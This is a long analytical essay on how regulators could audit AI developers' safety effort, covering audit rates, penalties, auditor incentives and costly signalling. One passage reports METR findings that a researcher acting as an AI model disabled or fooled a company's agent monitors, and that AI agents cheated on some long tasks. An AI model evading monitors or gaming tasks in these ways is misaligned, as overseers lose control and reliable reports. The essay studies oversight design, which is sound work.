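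The form of the penalty also affects whether the required audit rate changes with the reward. Das and colleagues give two real rules from outside AI. China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, while Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid amount plus up to $100. If the fine F is a multiple of the reward R, as in the Chinese rule, the required audit rate doesn't depend on the reward. It is 25% when F is five times R and 12.5% when F is ten times R. With a fixed surcharge of 120 on top of the lost reward, the rate rises from 25% when R is 30 to 42% when R is 60. A multiple is the safer design if later governments are likely to make the audited track more generous, as long as developers can pay the fine.

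### Penalties with and without a ceiling

If the penalty F had no limit, the regulator would need to audit almost no firms. Armstrong and Sappington show that this works even with an inaccurate audit, so long as the firm cares only about its average payoff and the audit result depends at least slightly on the truth. The regulator pays the firm when the audit supports its claim and penalizes it when the audit doesn't.

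In the AI example, suppose an audited developer receives 10 for passing and pays 190 for failing. The diligent developer passes 95% of the time, so it breaks even on average. The lax developer, making no effort, loses an average of 150 per audit, so an audit rate of 20% is enough to offset a reward of 30. If the regulator multiplies both the payment for passing and the penalty for failing by ten, an audit rate of 2% is enough, and the diligent developer still breaks even.

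The law and a developer's wealth both limit how large a penalty can be. If no developer can pay more than 400, the audit rate at R = 30 can't fall below 9.4%. Large penalties also expose the diligent developer to large losses when the auditor makes a mistake. At F = 1,200 and the lowest workable audit rate, it would have about a 1 in 640 chance each year of losing 1,200 this way. A large company might ignore that risk, but the loss could put a startup out of business. Armstrong and Sappington note that a firm's dislike of risk can make such extreme payments too costly to use.

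Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help, but in their model an audit never penalizes an honest person. If audits can wrongly fail a diligent developer, a higher penalty helps only if the regulator lowers the audit rate to match. A regulator that doubled both the penalty F and the audit rate q after a scandal would quadruple the diligent developer's expected losses.

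When penalties are capped, a utility regulator again leaves the low-cost firm some profit and distorts the price it sets for the high-cost firm. An AI regulator has fewer options. If the penalty for failing an audit is below 26.7, no reward separates the two developers, even with an audit every year. Making the standard track more burdensome wouldn't help, because it would make the audited track more attractive to both developers by the same amount.

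### Which claims to audit

The theory of paying to check what people report goes back to *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). Costly state verification means that one party knows a fact and the other can learn it only by paying for an inspection. In Townsend's main example, the owner of a business knows how much a project earned and an outside investor doesn't. They must agree in advance which reports will trigger an inspection and how much the owner will pay in each case.

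Without an inspection, the payment can't depend on what only the owner knows, because the owner would always report whatever led to the smallest payment. So the owner pays a fixed sum whenever there is no inspection. An owner who says the project earned too little to cover that sum must undergo an inspection, and pays less if the report is true. A bond works roughly this way, with bankruptcy as the inspection. Insurance with a deductible has the same structure, since the insurer checks only claims for losses above the deductible.

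The investor inspects only reports of low earnings because nobody gains by exaggerating how much they owe. For a similar reason, the regulator in Baron and Besanko's model audits only utilities that report high costs. On the AI menu, a developer makes the profitable claim by joining the audited track, so the regulator should spend nothing on deep audits of the standard track. According to Armstrong and Sappington, the regulator chooses how often to audit a high-cost report by weighing the cost of audits against the benefit of better information. In an important case in Baron and Besanko's analysis, the regulator can set prices without regard to the audits, but the right audit policy depends on the price. Similarly, the audit rate on the AI menu has to rise with the reward.

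Townsend first assumed that an inspection follows every report of low earnings, then showed that random inspection can be better. If inspection is certain, an owner who falsely reports low earnings does strictly worse than an honest one. The parties can therefore save part of the cost by lowering the chance of inspection somewhat, without making the lie profitable. If there is no limit to how badly off a liar can end up, they can bring the chance as close to zero as they like, but not to zero, because then nothing would deter the lie. Townsend regarded the advantage of random inspection as a serious criticism of the simpler contracts in the rest of the paper. The result helps a regulator with few auditors, as long as developers believe that the announced audits will take place.

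### Paying developers that pass

So far the reward has gone to every developer on the audited track. The regulator could instead pay part of it only to developers that pass an audit. Suppose the law limits F to 50. The cheapest menu then has a reward of 21.3 and an audit rate of 53.3%. If the regulator cuts the reward for joining to 8 and adds a bonus of 50 for passing an audit, the lowest audit rate that separates the developers falls to 26.7%.

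Developers respond to the difference in payoff between passing and failing an audit. The bonus raises that difference from 50 to 100, so only half as many audits are needed. The average payment to the diligent developer, taking wrongful failures into account, is 20 under either menu. The lax developer gets little from the bonus because it passes only one audit in five.

Economists found this principle in studies of tax and insurance. Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989), among others, describe schemes that combine costly verification with payments. When a government must pay to observe a taxpayer's income, it should, under very general conditions, audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers it finds truthful, so that an honest taxpayer can welcome an audit.

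Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, reach a similar result for a regulator that has fewer audits than firms and can't use fines or cash rewards. One of their illustrations is pollution permits. Each firm wants as many permits as it can get, while the regulator wants to give it the number that suits its costs, which only the firm knows. An audit reveals that number without error. The best scheme works like this:

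1. The regulator sets a basic allowance. A firm can take it without any chance of an audit.
2. A firm that asks for more enters a pool for random audits. Larger requests bring a higher chance of an audit.
3. If an audit confirms the request, the firm gets all of it.
4. If the firm escapes an audit, it generally gets less than it asked for.
5. If an audit shows that the firm lied, it gets nothing, not even the basic allowance.

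An unaudited firm gets θ / (1 − Q), where θ is the basic allowance and Q is the chance of an audit for its request. A firm that lies gets this amount with probability 1 − Q and otherwise gets nothing, so every lie yields θ on average, the same as taking the basic allowance.

The worked example has two firms and one audit, and the right allowance for each firm is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under one measure of the regulator's losses, the basic allowance is 0.16. A firm that asks for 0.30 faces a 30% chance of an audit. It gets 0.30 if the audit confirms its request and 0.23 if there is no audit. A firm that lies to make the same request gets 0.23 if it isn't audited and nothing if it is, which averages 0.16. A firm that asks for the maximum of 1 faces an 82% chance of an audit and gets 0.89 without one, so a liar again gets 0.16 on average.

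If some lie were less profitable than the rest, the regulator would be wasting resources deterring it. It could audit that request less often or give unaudited firms more of what they asked for. The basic allowance has to be more than some firms should have, because a firm with almost nothing to lose would otherwise risk a large request.

Halac and Yared (2016) analyse a similar problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, where the regulator can't audit at random. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets firms take anything up to a threshold or request an audit to get more. Brzustowski and Erlanson find that a regulator does better if it can randomize, because it can make lying unprofitable without auditing every large request.

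An AI regulator could follow this scheme by treating relief from obligations as the thing every developer wants. The standard track would be the basic allowance. A developer on the audited track would get partial relief on joining, then full relief if it passed an audit or heavier obligations than the standard track's if it failed. This would be useful where the law lets a regulator vary obligations but not impose large fines.

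Carrying the scheme over to safety effort raises two difficulties. Brzustowski and Erlanson's auditors check a fixed fact and never make mistakes, while an auditor of safety effort checks what a developer chose to do and will sometimes get it wrong. The scheme also treats equally honest firms differently depending on which ones are randomly chosen for audit. Brzustowski and Erlanson acknowledge that this may look unfair and compare it with the lotteries that some funders use to award research grants. On the menu with the bonus of 50, the diligent developer loses 12 in a year without an audit and gains 38 in a year when it passes one. A large company can absorb the losses in years without an audit, but a small one may choose the standard track for its predictable costs.

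### A fixed number of auditors

Regulators often have a fixed staff, so the audit rate depends on how many developers join. Suppose 8 developers are diligent and 12 are lax, and the regulator can carry out 2 deep audits a year. The reward is 30 and F is 200. If only the diligent developers join, each faces a 25% chance of an audit. If one lax developer joined them, the chance would fall to 22%, but that developer's expected penalty would be 36, more than the reward, so it stays out.

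But if all 20 join, the audit rate is only 10%. A developer that makes no effort then expects to lose 16 and gains 30, so lax developers profit from joining. The diligent ones stop making an effort, because it would cost them 20 and save them only 15. The same menu can therefore produce either separation or pooling in which no one makes an effort, depending on what developers expect each other to do. Joining becomes profitable for lax developers once three of them join together.

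Das and colleagues deal with this kind of problem by judging an audit policy on the worst outcome in which nobody would want to change their behaviour. By that standard, the regulator in the example needs to be able to do 4 audits a year, enough for a 20% audit rate if everyone joins. In a normal year it would do only 1 or 2. The spare capacity keeps the lax developers from joining together, though someone looking for savings might think it unnecessary.

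The regulator could instead limit the number of places. With 2 audits a year, it can supervise 10 developers at an audit rate of 20%, and auditing 20 developers half as often would achieve nothing. If more than 10 apply, it has to decide who gets a place. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, study how to allocate a fixed number of identical goods when the allocator can verify only some of the applicants and can't charge money. The best method uses two cutoffs and a lottery. Applicants above the higher cutoff get a good if they rank within the number available. Those between the cutoffs get one only if they rank within the smaller number that can be verified, and a lottery allocates any goods left.

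Brzustowski and Erlanson find that a regulator does better when the number of firms and the number of audits grow in proportion. For example, 20 audits for 100 firms work better than one audit for 5, because the number of firms making large claims is more predictable in a bigger group. Very few companies develop the most advanced AI, so a national regulator would get little of this advantage. Several countries could get more of it by sharing auditors.

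*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) examines how to divide a limited number of inspections among companies. In the model, a principal pays each company for its work. A company can save money by skipping safety measures, but it then risks a disaster, in which case the principal pays it nothing. An inspection shows whether the company took the measures. If it didn't, it loses its payment but owes no fine.

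In Fallah and Jordan's model, higher pay reduces the need for inspections. Suppose safety measures cost a company 20, skipping them leads to disaster 5% of the time, and the company can offer only one kind of service. The chance of inspection must be at least 65% if the principal pays the company 30, but only 30% if it pays 60, because the company then has more to lose. On the AI menu, raising the reward from 30 to 60 doubled the audit rate. The results differ because Fallah and Jordan's principal wants every company to take the safety measures and has no reason to keep any out. A regulator that wants the lax developer to stay on the standard track can't reduce audits by paying more.

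Dividing inspections evenly can be wasteful. In one example, the principal gains more than 3 from a company if the chance of inspection is ten percentage points above the minimum, but less than 1.3 if it is five points above. With two identical companies, the principal therefore does better to give all ten points to one than to give five to each. More expensive safety measures don't always call for more inspections, since the principal may rely on higher pay instead.

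Their most worrying result for an AI regulator is that a company can gain by making itself hard to inspect. Suppose companies are identical except that half of them are more expensive to inspect, and none needs a minimum amount of inspection. If there are enough companies, the principal spends its whole inspection budget on the cheaper half, and the others may earn more because they escape inspection. An AI developer might make itself hard to inspect by keeping poor records or spreading its safety work across many teams. The regulator can remove the advantage by auditing everyone on the track at the same rate, however difficult the audit, and charging each developer the cost of its own audit.

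## What a deep audit of an AI developer can establish

In the calculations so far, the auditor fails a developer that made no effort 80% of the time (d) and one that made the effort 5% of the time (a). In practice, both rates depend on what the auditor looks at, how much the developer lets the auditor see, and who pays for the work. The gap between the rates matters most, because qF must equal 20 / (d − a) in the cheapest menu that attracts the diligent developer.

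### Effort, luck and presentation

If the auditor checks only whether the developer caused a serious harm during the year, a developer that made no effort fails 5% of the time and one that made the effort fails 1% of the time, since those are their chances of causing such a harm. The gap is 0.04, so qF has to be 500 instead of 26.7. The diligent developer needed to have the same 500 at stake on the liability track.

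Suppose the auditor reads a safety report that the developer wrote for the audit. If a lax developer can pay someone to write a report as good as a careful developer's, the auditor will fail both equally often, and no penalty for failing will separate them.

A useful audit looks for evidence that a developer can hardly produce without doing the safety work, and that doesn't depend on whether the year happened to go well. The auditor shouldn't fail a developer just because its testing turned up a dangerous ability, since finding such problems is part of the safety work.

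The developer's promise also has to be specific enough to check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the leading AI companies. They observe that outside assessors mostly measure how systems behave and seldom confirm what companies claim, partly because the claims are too vague. On the audited track, a developer should have to state in advance which tests it will run on which models, what results would delay a release, and who has the power to delay it.

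### Test results as a bet

The least intrusive audit would use only test results, which an auditor can collect without seeing any internal records. Singh and colleagues design a regulation of this kind, in which a licence is a bet on how the developer's model will perform. The developer pays a fee to enter the market. The licence then earns it an amount that depends on the test results, up to a cap. The regulator has to meet two conditions:

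- A developer that breaks the rule can't expect to earn back the fee under any licence on offer.
- A developer that meets the rule can expect to earn more than the fee under at least one licence.

In one version, the fee is a stake that grows or shrinks with every test question. Suppose the rule requires more than 80% accuracy, the fee is 15 and the cap is 250. Each correct answer raises the stake by 10% and each wrong answer cuts it by 40%, so at exactly 80% accuracy the gains and losses balance on average. A developer whose model gets 90 of 100 questions right multiplies its stake by 32, which is enough to reach the cap. If the model gets only 80 right, the stake falls to about 1.

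Singh and colleagues used the same fee and cap in an experiment with two image classifiers that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds. The regulator wanted to prevent classifiers from relying on the picture's background, which one did often and the other did less. The licence of the classifier that relied less on the background grew to the cap, while the other classifier never earned back its fee.

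The arithmetic of bets also explains why a developer can defeat some rules by mixing models. The two models described earlier each broke a rule about accuracy for two groups of users, one scoring 95% and 70% and the other 70% and 95%. Under the first condition, a developer using either model can't expect to earn more than the fee. A developer that picks between them at random expects the average of the two earnings, which can't be more than the fee either. But the mixture is 82.5% accurate for both groups, which meets the rule, so the second condition requires that the developer expect to earn more than the fee. No licence can therefore satisfy both conditions. A single model with 82.5% accuracy for both groups produces the same test results as the mixture, so the regulator has to admit both or exclude both.

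The contradiction disappears only if every mixture of failing results also counts as failing, which is the convexity the theorem requires. The set of failing results must also be closed, meaning it includes its boundary. A developer exactly at the threshold must count as failing, because developers just below it can't earn back the fee and its expected payoff can't jump above theirs.

Unlike most checklists, a single accuracy requirement meets these conditions, because mixing two models that each score 80% or lower can't produce one that scores above 80%.

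To catch every mixture in the two-group example, the regulator would have to reject any model whose average accuracy over the two groups is 90% or less, because a developer could mix a model scoring 100% and 80% with one scoring 80% and 100%. That would also reject an honest developer's model that scores 88% for both groups. Singh and colleagues suggest regulating a weighted average of the groups' accuracy instead. The regulator could enforce such a rule, but if it required an average above 80%, it would admit the model that scores 95% and 70%, which the checklist was meant to reject.

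An auditor with inside access can avoid this dilemma by checking whether the developer's system sends queries to one good model or to two bad ones. Test results are evidence about the product, so an auditor also needs inside access to learn much about the developer's effort.

### Evidence inside the company

An auditor could examine at least five kinds of internal evidence, and a developer could fake any of them. Brundage and colleagues propose most of the checks in the last column.

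| Evidence | How a developer could fake it | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test records | Keep only the favourable results, or test a different version of the model | Rerun a sample of the tests, add private ones, and confirm that the tested model is the one in use |
| Staff and computing power spent on safety | Relabel ordinary product work as safety work | Interview staff and compare the claimed projects with records of computing use |
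| Incident logs | Leave incidents out or describe them as minor | Sample the raw logs and give employees a protected way to report omissions |
| Security | Defend the public product well and leave the stored model weights exposed | Have experts try to break in |
| Decisions to release | Write the justification after the decision | Read records from the time and ask the people involved how they decided |

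Staffing is probably the weakest evidence of effort, because a company can employ a hundred safety researchers and ignore them. Release decisions are probably the strongest evidence, because a developer that delays a profitable launch over a safety finding gives up money to do so. But if testing found nothing serious that year, there may be no such decision to examine.

An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from an audit whose findings are all correct, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer may run dozens of models, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, and show the auditor the best-behaved one. It may loosen a filter or give a model new tools the week after the auditor leaves. Such errors can happen without dishonesty, but they also give a lax developer an easy way to pass.

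### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much an outsider can rely on the result. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its interface, some internal documents, key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
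| 2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's workings, samples of training and test logs, computing and decision records, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, undisclosed models |
| 3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Every model in full, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
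| 4, very high | Continuous | As at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it, level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 possibly in late 2027. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

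Finding people to do the audits looks harder than paying for them. At an audit rate of 18.75%, a $1 million level 2 audit would cost an average of about $190,000 a year for each developer on the audited track, compared with $20 million for the diligent developer's safety effort. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. An audit also takes up the developer's own staff time and creates a risk that secrets leak.

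The menu works only if the auditor can also catch a lax developer that joins the audited track and promises work it doesn't intend to do, which is a harder problem. At level 2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical of the rest. They would probably still notice if a developer had done nothing, because many employees would have to keep up the lie through months of interviews. A developer that did a third of what it promised would be much harder to catch. So d may be high for a developer that makes no effort and low for one that makes a partial effort.

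At level 3, auditors could uncover most concealment, but they would have to stay for years, and the regulator would lose the saving from auditing only some developers at random. As a compromise, the regulator could require every developer on the audited track to deposit copies of its test results, computing records and release decisions each month. The regulator would then choose at random whose records to examine in depth. Developers could still deposit false records, but they would have to do so before knowing whether anyone would read them, and they couldn't rewrite them afterwards.

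The regulator could also begin with a cheap check and carry out a deep audit only if something looks wrong. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies this idea for customers who buy text from an AI provider and can't see whether it used a cheaper model. The customer first checks a crude signal, such as the length of the answer, then decides whether to pay for a proper evaluation. In one of the paper's examples, the first check reveals nothing, and the cost of the evaluation uses up the whole benefit of the deal.

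In the running example, suppose a quick review of records raises suspicion about 90% of developers that made no effort and 20% of those that made an effort, and the regulator deeply audits only the suspected developers. If the two checks make independent errors, d becomes 0.72 and a becomes 0.01. With a reward of 30 and a penalty of 200, the regulator has to review about 21% of developers a year, slightly more than before, but it deeply audits only about 4% of diligent developers, down from 18.75%.

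The saving depends on lax developers not learning to pass the review. If they learn to look suspicious only 20% of the time, d drops to 0.16 and the regulator has to review 94% of developers. The regulator should therefore deeply audit some developers that passed, to find out whether the review still works.

### What developers let evaluators see

Most outside evaluators have had far less access than a deep audit needs. According to Brundage and colleagues, they usually test a model through the same interface the public uses, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. They rarely if ever see training data, and developers sometimes update the model during the test, which makes the earlier results useless.

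The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the reasoning those models write out before answering, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.

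METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An auditor could hardly have learned either fact from a written description of the software. METR also found that AI agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs of its long tasks. An auditor who only collects test scores can therefore credit a model with work it didn't do.

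But the companies took part on terms that would keep a menu from working. Until a company approved the release of its private information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. It could also remove such information from the report, and METR disclosed a removal only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It openly reports these limits and stands by its conclusions.

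If a developer on the audited track could withdraw silently, it would never fail an audit, so withdrawing has to count as failing. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already may.

### Developers that work on passing

A developer can also spend money on passing the audit instead of on safety. Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024), in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, give the example of Volkswagen. Its executives discovered that a new engine would break American clean-air rules, and they had software written to evade the emissions tests, which was cheaper than fitting better equipment.

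Suppose either developer in the running example can spend 10 on looking good, perhaps by testing one flagship model properly and hiding the rest. This cuts its chance of failing an audit from 80% to 20%. With a reward of 30, an audit rate of 18.75% and a penalty of 200, a developer that does this gains 12.5 a year (30 − 10 − 7.5). The lax developer therefore joins the audited track. The diligent developer gains only about 8 by making the effort, so it switches to looking good as well. The menu no longer separates the two, because both choose the audited track without doing the work they promised.

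To restore separation with the same reward and penalty, the regulator has to raise the audit rate to 50%. If developers who only tried to look good failed the audit just 5% of the time, the same as those who made a real effort, no audit rate would restore separation as long as looking good cost less than 20.

Larger penalties make evasion more attractive, a point Wang and colleagues trace to work by Malik in 1990. At an audit rate of 18.75%, cutting the chance of failing an audit from 80% to 20% is worth 22.5 a year when the penalty is 200 and 45 when it is 400. This effect weakens the case for rare audits with enormous penalties, since a company facing them may be willing to pay for very good evasion.

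In their own model, a firm discovers a problem at some unpredictable time and can report it, quietly fix it or hide it. The inspecting side carries out audits and also offers to pay part of the repair bill if the firm reports the problem. When the firm can defeat an audit completely, the best policy runs in cycles:

1. At the start of a cycle no audits take place, and the firm's share of the repair bill rises the longer it goes without reporting a problem.
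2. The share stops rising when it equals the cost of evading an audit, because a firm asked to pay more would hide the problem.
3. An audit then comes at a random time. If it finds nothing, the firm's share drops back and a new cycle begins.

An AI regulator could borrow the second step by charging a much smaller penalty to a developer that admits it has fallen behind on its promised work. The penalty would still have to be large enough that a lax developer who joined the track, did nothing and confessed would lose more than it gained from the reward.

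The regulator can also make evasion harder. Brundage and colleagues propose preventing companies from seeing the auditor's test questions or training models on them, and paying employees who report hidden computing use. These measures are promising because a developer that hides most of its models needs many people to keep quiet.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries that use private auditors, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories must submit a yearly emissions audit.

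The existing rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certification for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings. When independent engineers measured the same factories, they found that 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

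The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
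- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest ones cut their emissions most. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

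Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part contributed, because every factory in the treated group got the whole package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor to file a false report.

The same reasoning applies to the AI menu. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer made no effort, which carries a penalty of 200, and a second team repeats one audit in five. A false pass would have an 80% chance of saving the developer 200. That is an expected saving of 160, which it could share with the auditor. To make the deal unattractive, the two of them would have to lose at least 800 on top of the penalty whenever the second team exposed the false report. In the example's units that is $800 million, far more than an auditing firm that earns $1 million for the job could pay, so most of the extra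 loss would have to fall on the developer. With a penalty of 50, the extra loss would need to be only 200, which is one more reason to prefer frequent audits with moderate penalties.

Outright bribes may be rare among well-known auditors, but the prospect of future work can have the same effect. Brundage and colleagues recall that Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it before Enron's accounting scandal. Other professions become concerned when a single client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. With so few frontier AI companies, auditors may find it hard to stay under that limit.

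Evaluators can depend on a company without taking fees from it. Companies that worked with METR on pilot risk assessments also supplied model access and tokens (units of model use) for its evaluations, research and engineering. A regulator could require developers to supply these to whichever auditor it assigns, and could pay the auditor from an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues list such a levy among several alternatives but don't recommend any of them, because there is little evidence about which works best.

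Randomly assigning auditors would be harder than in Gujarat, where the experiment drew on 42 auditing firms in its first year and nobody disputed how to measure smoke. Few organizations can audit a frontier AI developer, and two good teams might disagree about whether its safety work was adequate. Repeat audits would work best on narrow questions, such as whether a developer ran a promised test on a particular version of a model. The developer would have to keep that version so that auditors could check it again.

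### Paying auditors when there is nothing to find

Another way to motivate auditors would be to pay them for each unsafe company they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how this can fail. In its model, AI companies must hire private inspectors, and each inspector chooses whether to invest in good methods. The companies can see that choice before they decide how safe to be.

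In a numerical example, good methods cost an inspector 1 and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor methods cost nothing and catch nobody. The government pays the inspector 1.2 for each company caught. If companies behave safely whenever the inspector uses good methods, that inspector catches nobody and loses 1. Inspectors therefore do better by not investing in good methods, and companies then stop behaving safely.

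Bova and colleagues recommend paying inspectors every time, then taking the money back if they missed unsafe behavior. A good inspector facing safe companies earns 0.2 (1.2 − 1), while a poor one facing unsafe companies loses its payment and earns nothing. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good methods. Some inspectors in their simulations still choose poor methods, and investing in good ones isn't profitable if companies are unsafe whatever the inspector does.

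A screening menu that works leaves auditors almost nothing to find, because only diligent developers join the audited track, and they do the safety work. Auditors paid a bounty for each failure would therefore earn little and might be tempted to fail honest developers, which would raise a.

To take money back from an auditor who missed something, the regulator has to discover the miss, either by repeating audits or by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For example, an AI regulator could arrange for a few of a developer's employees to remove the records of a promised test before the auditor arrives. A series of these trials would also give a rough estimate of d. If auditors found 12 of 20 planted faults, the regulator might put d at 0.6 instead of 0.8.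 With a reward of 30 and a penalty of 200, it would then have to raise the audit rate from 18.75% to 25%.

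## Verification at the developer's request and other costly signals

A regulator that audits at random has to catch the developers that make no effort. A regulator could instead wait for diligent developers to come forward with evidence of their effort, since they gain from being recognized. But lax developers want the same treatment and will copy any evidence that is easy to produce.

### What makes a signal informative

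As with degrees in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an action is informative only if it costs a lax developer more than a diligent one and the reward for it lies between the two costs. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists costly signalling first among five reasons to believe someone who is trying to change your mind.

Suppose the regulator gives a reward of 30 to any developer that seems diligent. If donating 25 to a university's safety laboratory is enough to seem diligent, both developers in the running example will donate, but if it takes 35, neither will. No required donation separates them, because a dollar given away costs each of them a dollar. Safety effort costs one developer 20 and the other 60, so the regulator could separate them by asking for evidence that a developer can produce only by making the effort.

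Large sums can even mislead a regulator, because a lax developer with ten times the revenue will hardly notice 25. A regulator that is impressed by big donations will end up ranking developers by wealth. So a useful test of any proposed signal is whether a lax developer with more money would send it too. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, similarly asks how hard it would be to send the signal without doing what it stands for. Statements of ethical commitment are easy to fake when nothing else ties them to behavior.

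### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies a theory of costly signals to AI. The theory comes from international relations, where governments try to convince each other that they mean their threats and promises. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four kinds of cost by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards.

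| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET | Would a richer lax developer send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test its models | Yes, unless someone can detect and punish a broken promise |
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | A large investment in testing facilities | Yes, since it can build them and ignore the results |
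| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of its AI systems | It would promise this, but might stop once the checks became awkward |
| Reducible | Now, but it can earn the money back | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret | Yes, if such models also sell better |

Sunk and installment costs are the same for both developers unless the activity is easier for the diligent one. Tied-hands and reducible costs depend on later conduct, so they can differ between the two developers even when the sums at stake are equal. Suppose a developer deposits 50 and gets it back if a deep audit confirms its effort. With the error rates used so far, the diligent developer expects to lose 2.5 and a developer that makes no effort expects to lose 40. A promise backed by a fine of 50 and an audit that is sure to happen has the same expected costs. Both arrangements need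 an audit, but the deposit is safer for the regulator, which already holds the money if the developer goes bankrupt or disputes the result.

Quek also found in experiments that sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiments measured whether people believed a signal, not whether they were right to believe it. Quek adds that a sender may fail to pay future installments, so a promise to keep paying may need a second commitment to back it up.

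### What companies did after signalling

Promises of money or computing power for safety have been hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024 and moved some of the work elsewhere in the company, so outsiders could not tell how much of the promise had lapsed. OpenAI's foundation could keep its later $25 billion commitment without spending anything on the safety of OpenAI's own models.

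The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 included advancing safety research, but didn't specify how much to spend on it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using evidence the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. Signing was about equally easy for every company, and nobody monitored compliance afterward, so outsiders could learn little about a company from its signature. The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, since a company that kept its commitments without publishing anything would get zero.

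Published safety policies look more like tied hands, because they state what a company will do if its models become dangerous. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares four of them with later releases, drawing on the tracking of a watchdog called the Midas Project:

- **xAI** published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the rule didn't apply to a model built for coding.
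- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cyber capability "High". Gallagher says this should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that can also act on their own for long periods.
- **Google** had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. In February 2026 an updated reasoning mode scored 84.6% on a test where the underlying model had scored 31.1%. Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, then said it had carried out more.
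- **Anthropic** dropped its pledge to pause development, also in February 2026. It had already written a separate and thinner document to satisfy California's new AI law.

Gallagher is a critic, and the OpenAI and Google cases depend on disputed readings of the companies' promises. Those disputes weaken the promises as signals. A promise binds a company only if someone else can establish that the company broke it, and here each company interpreted its own promise.

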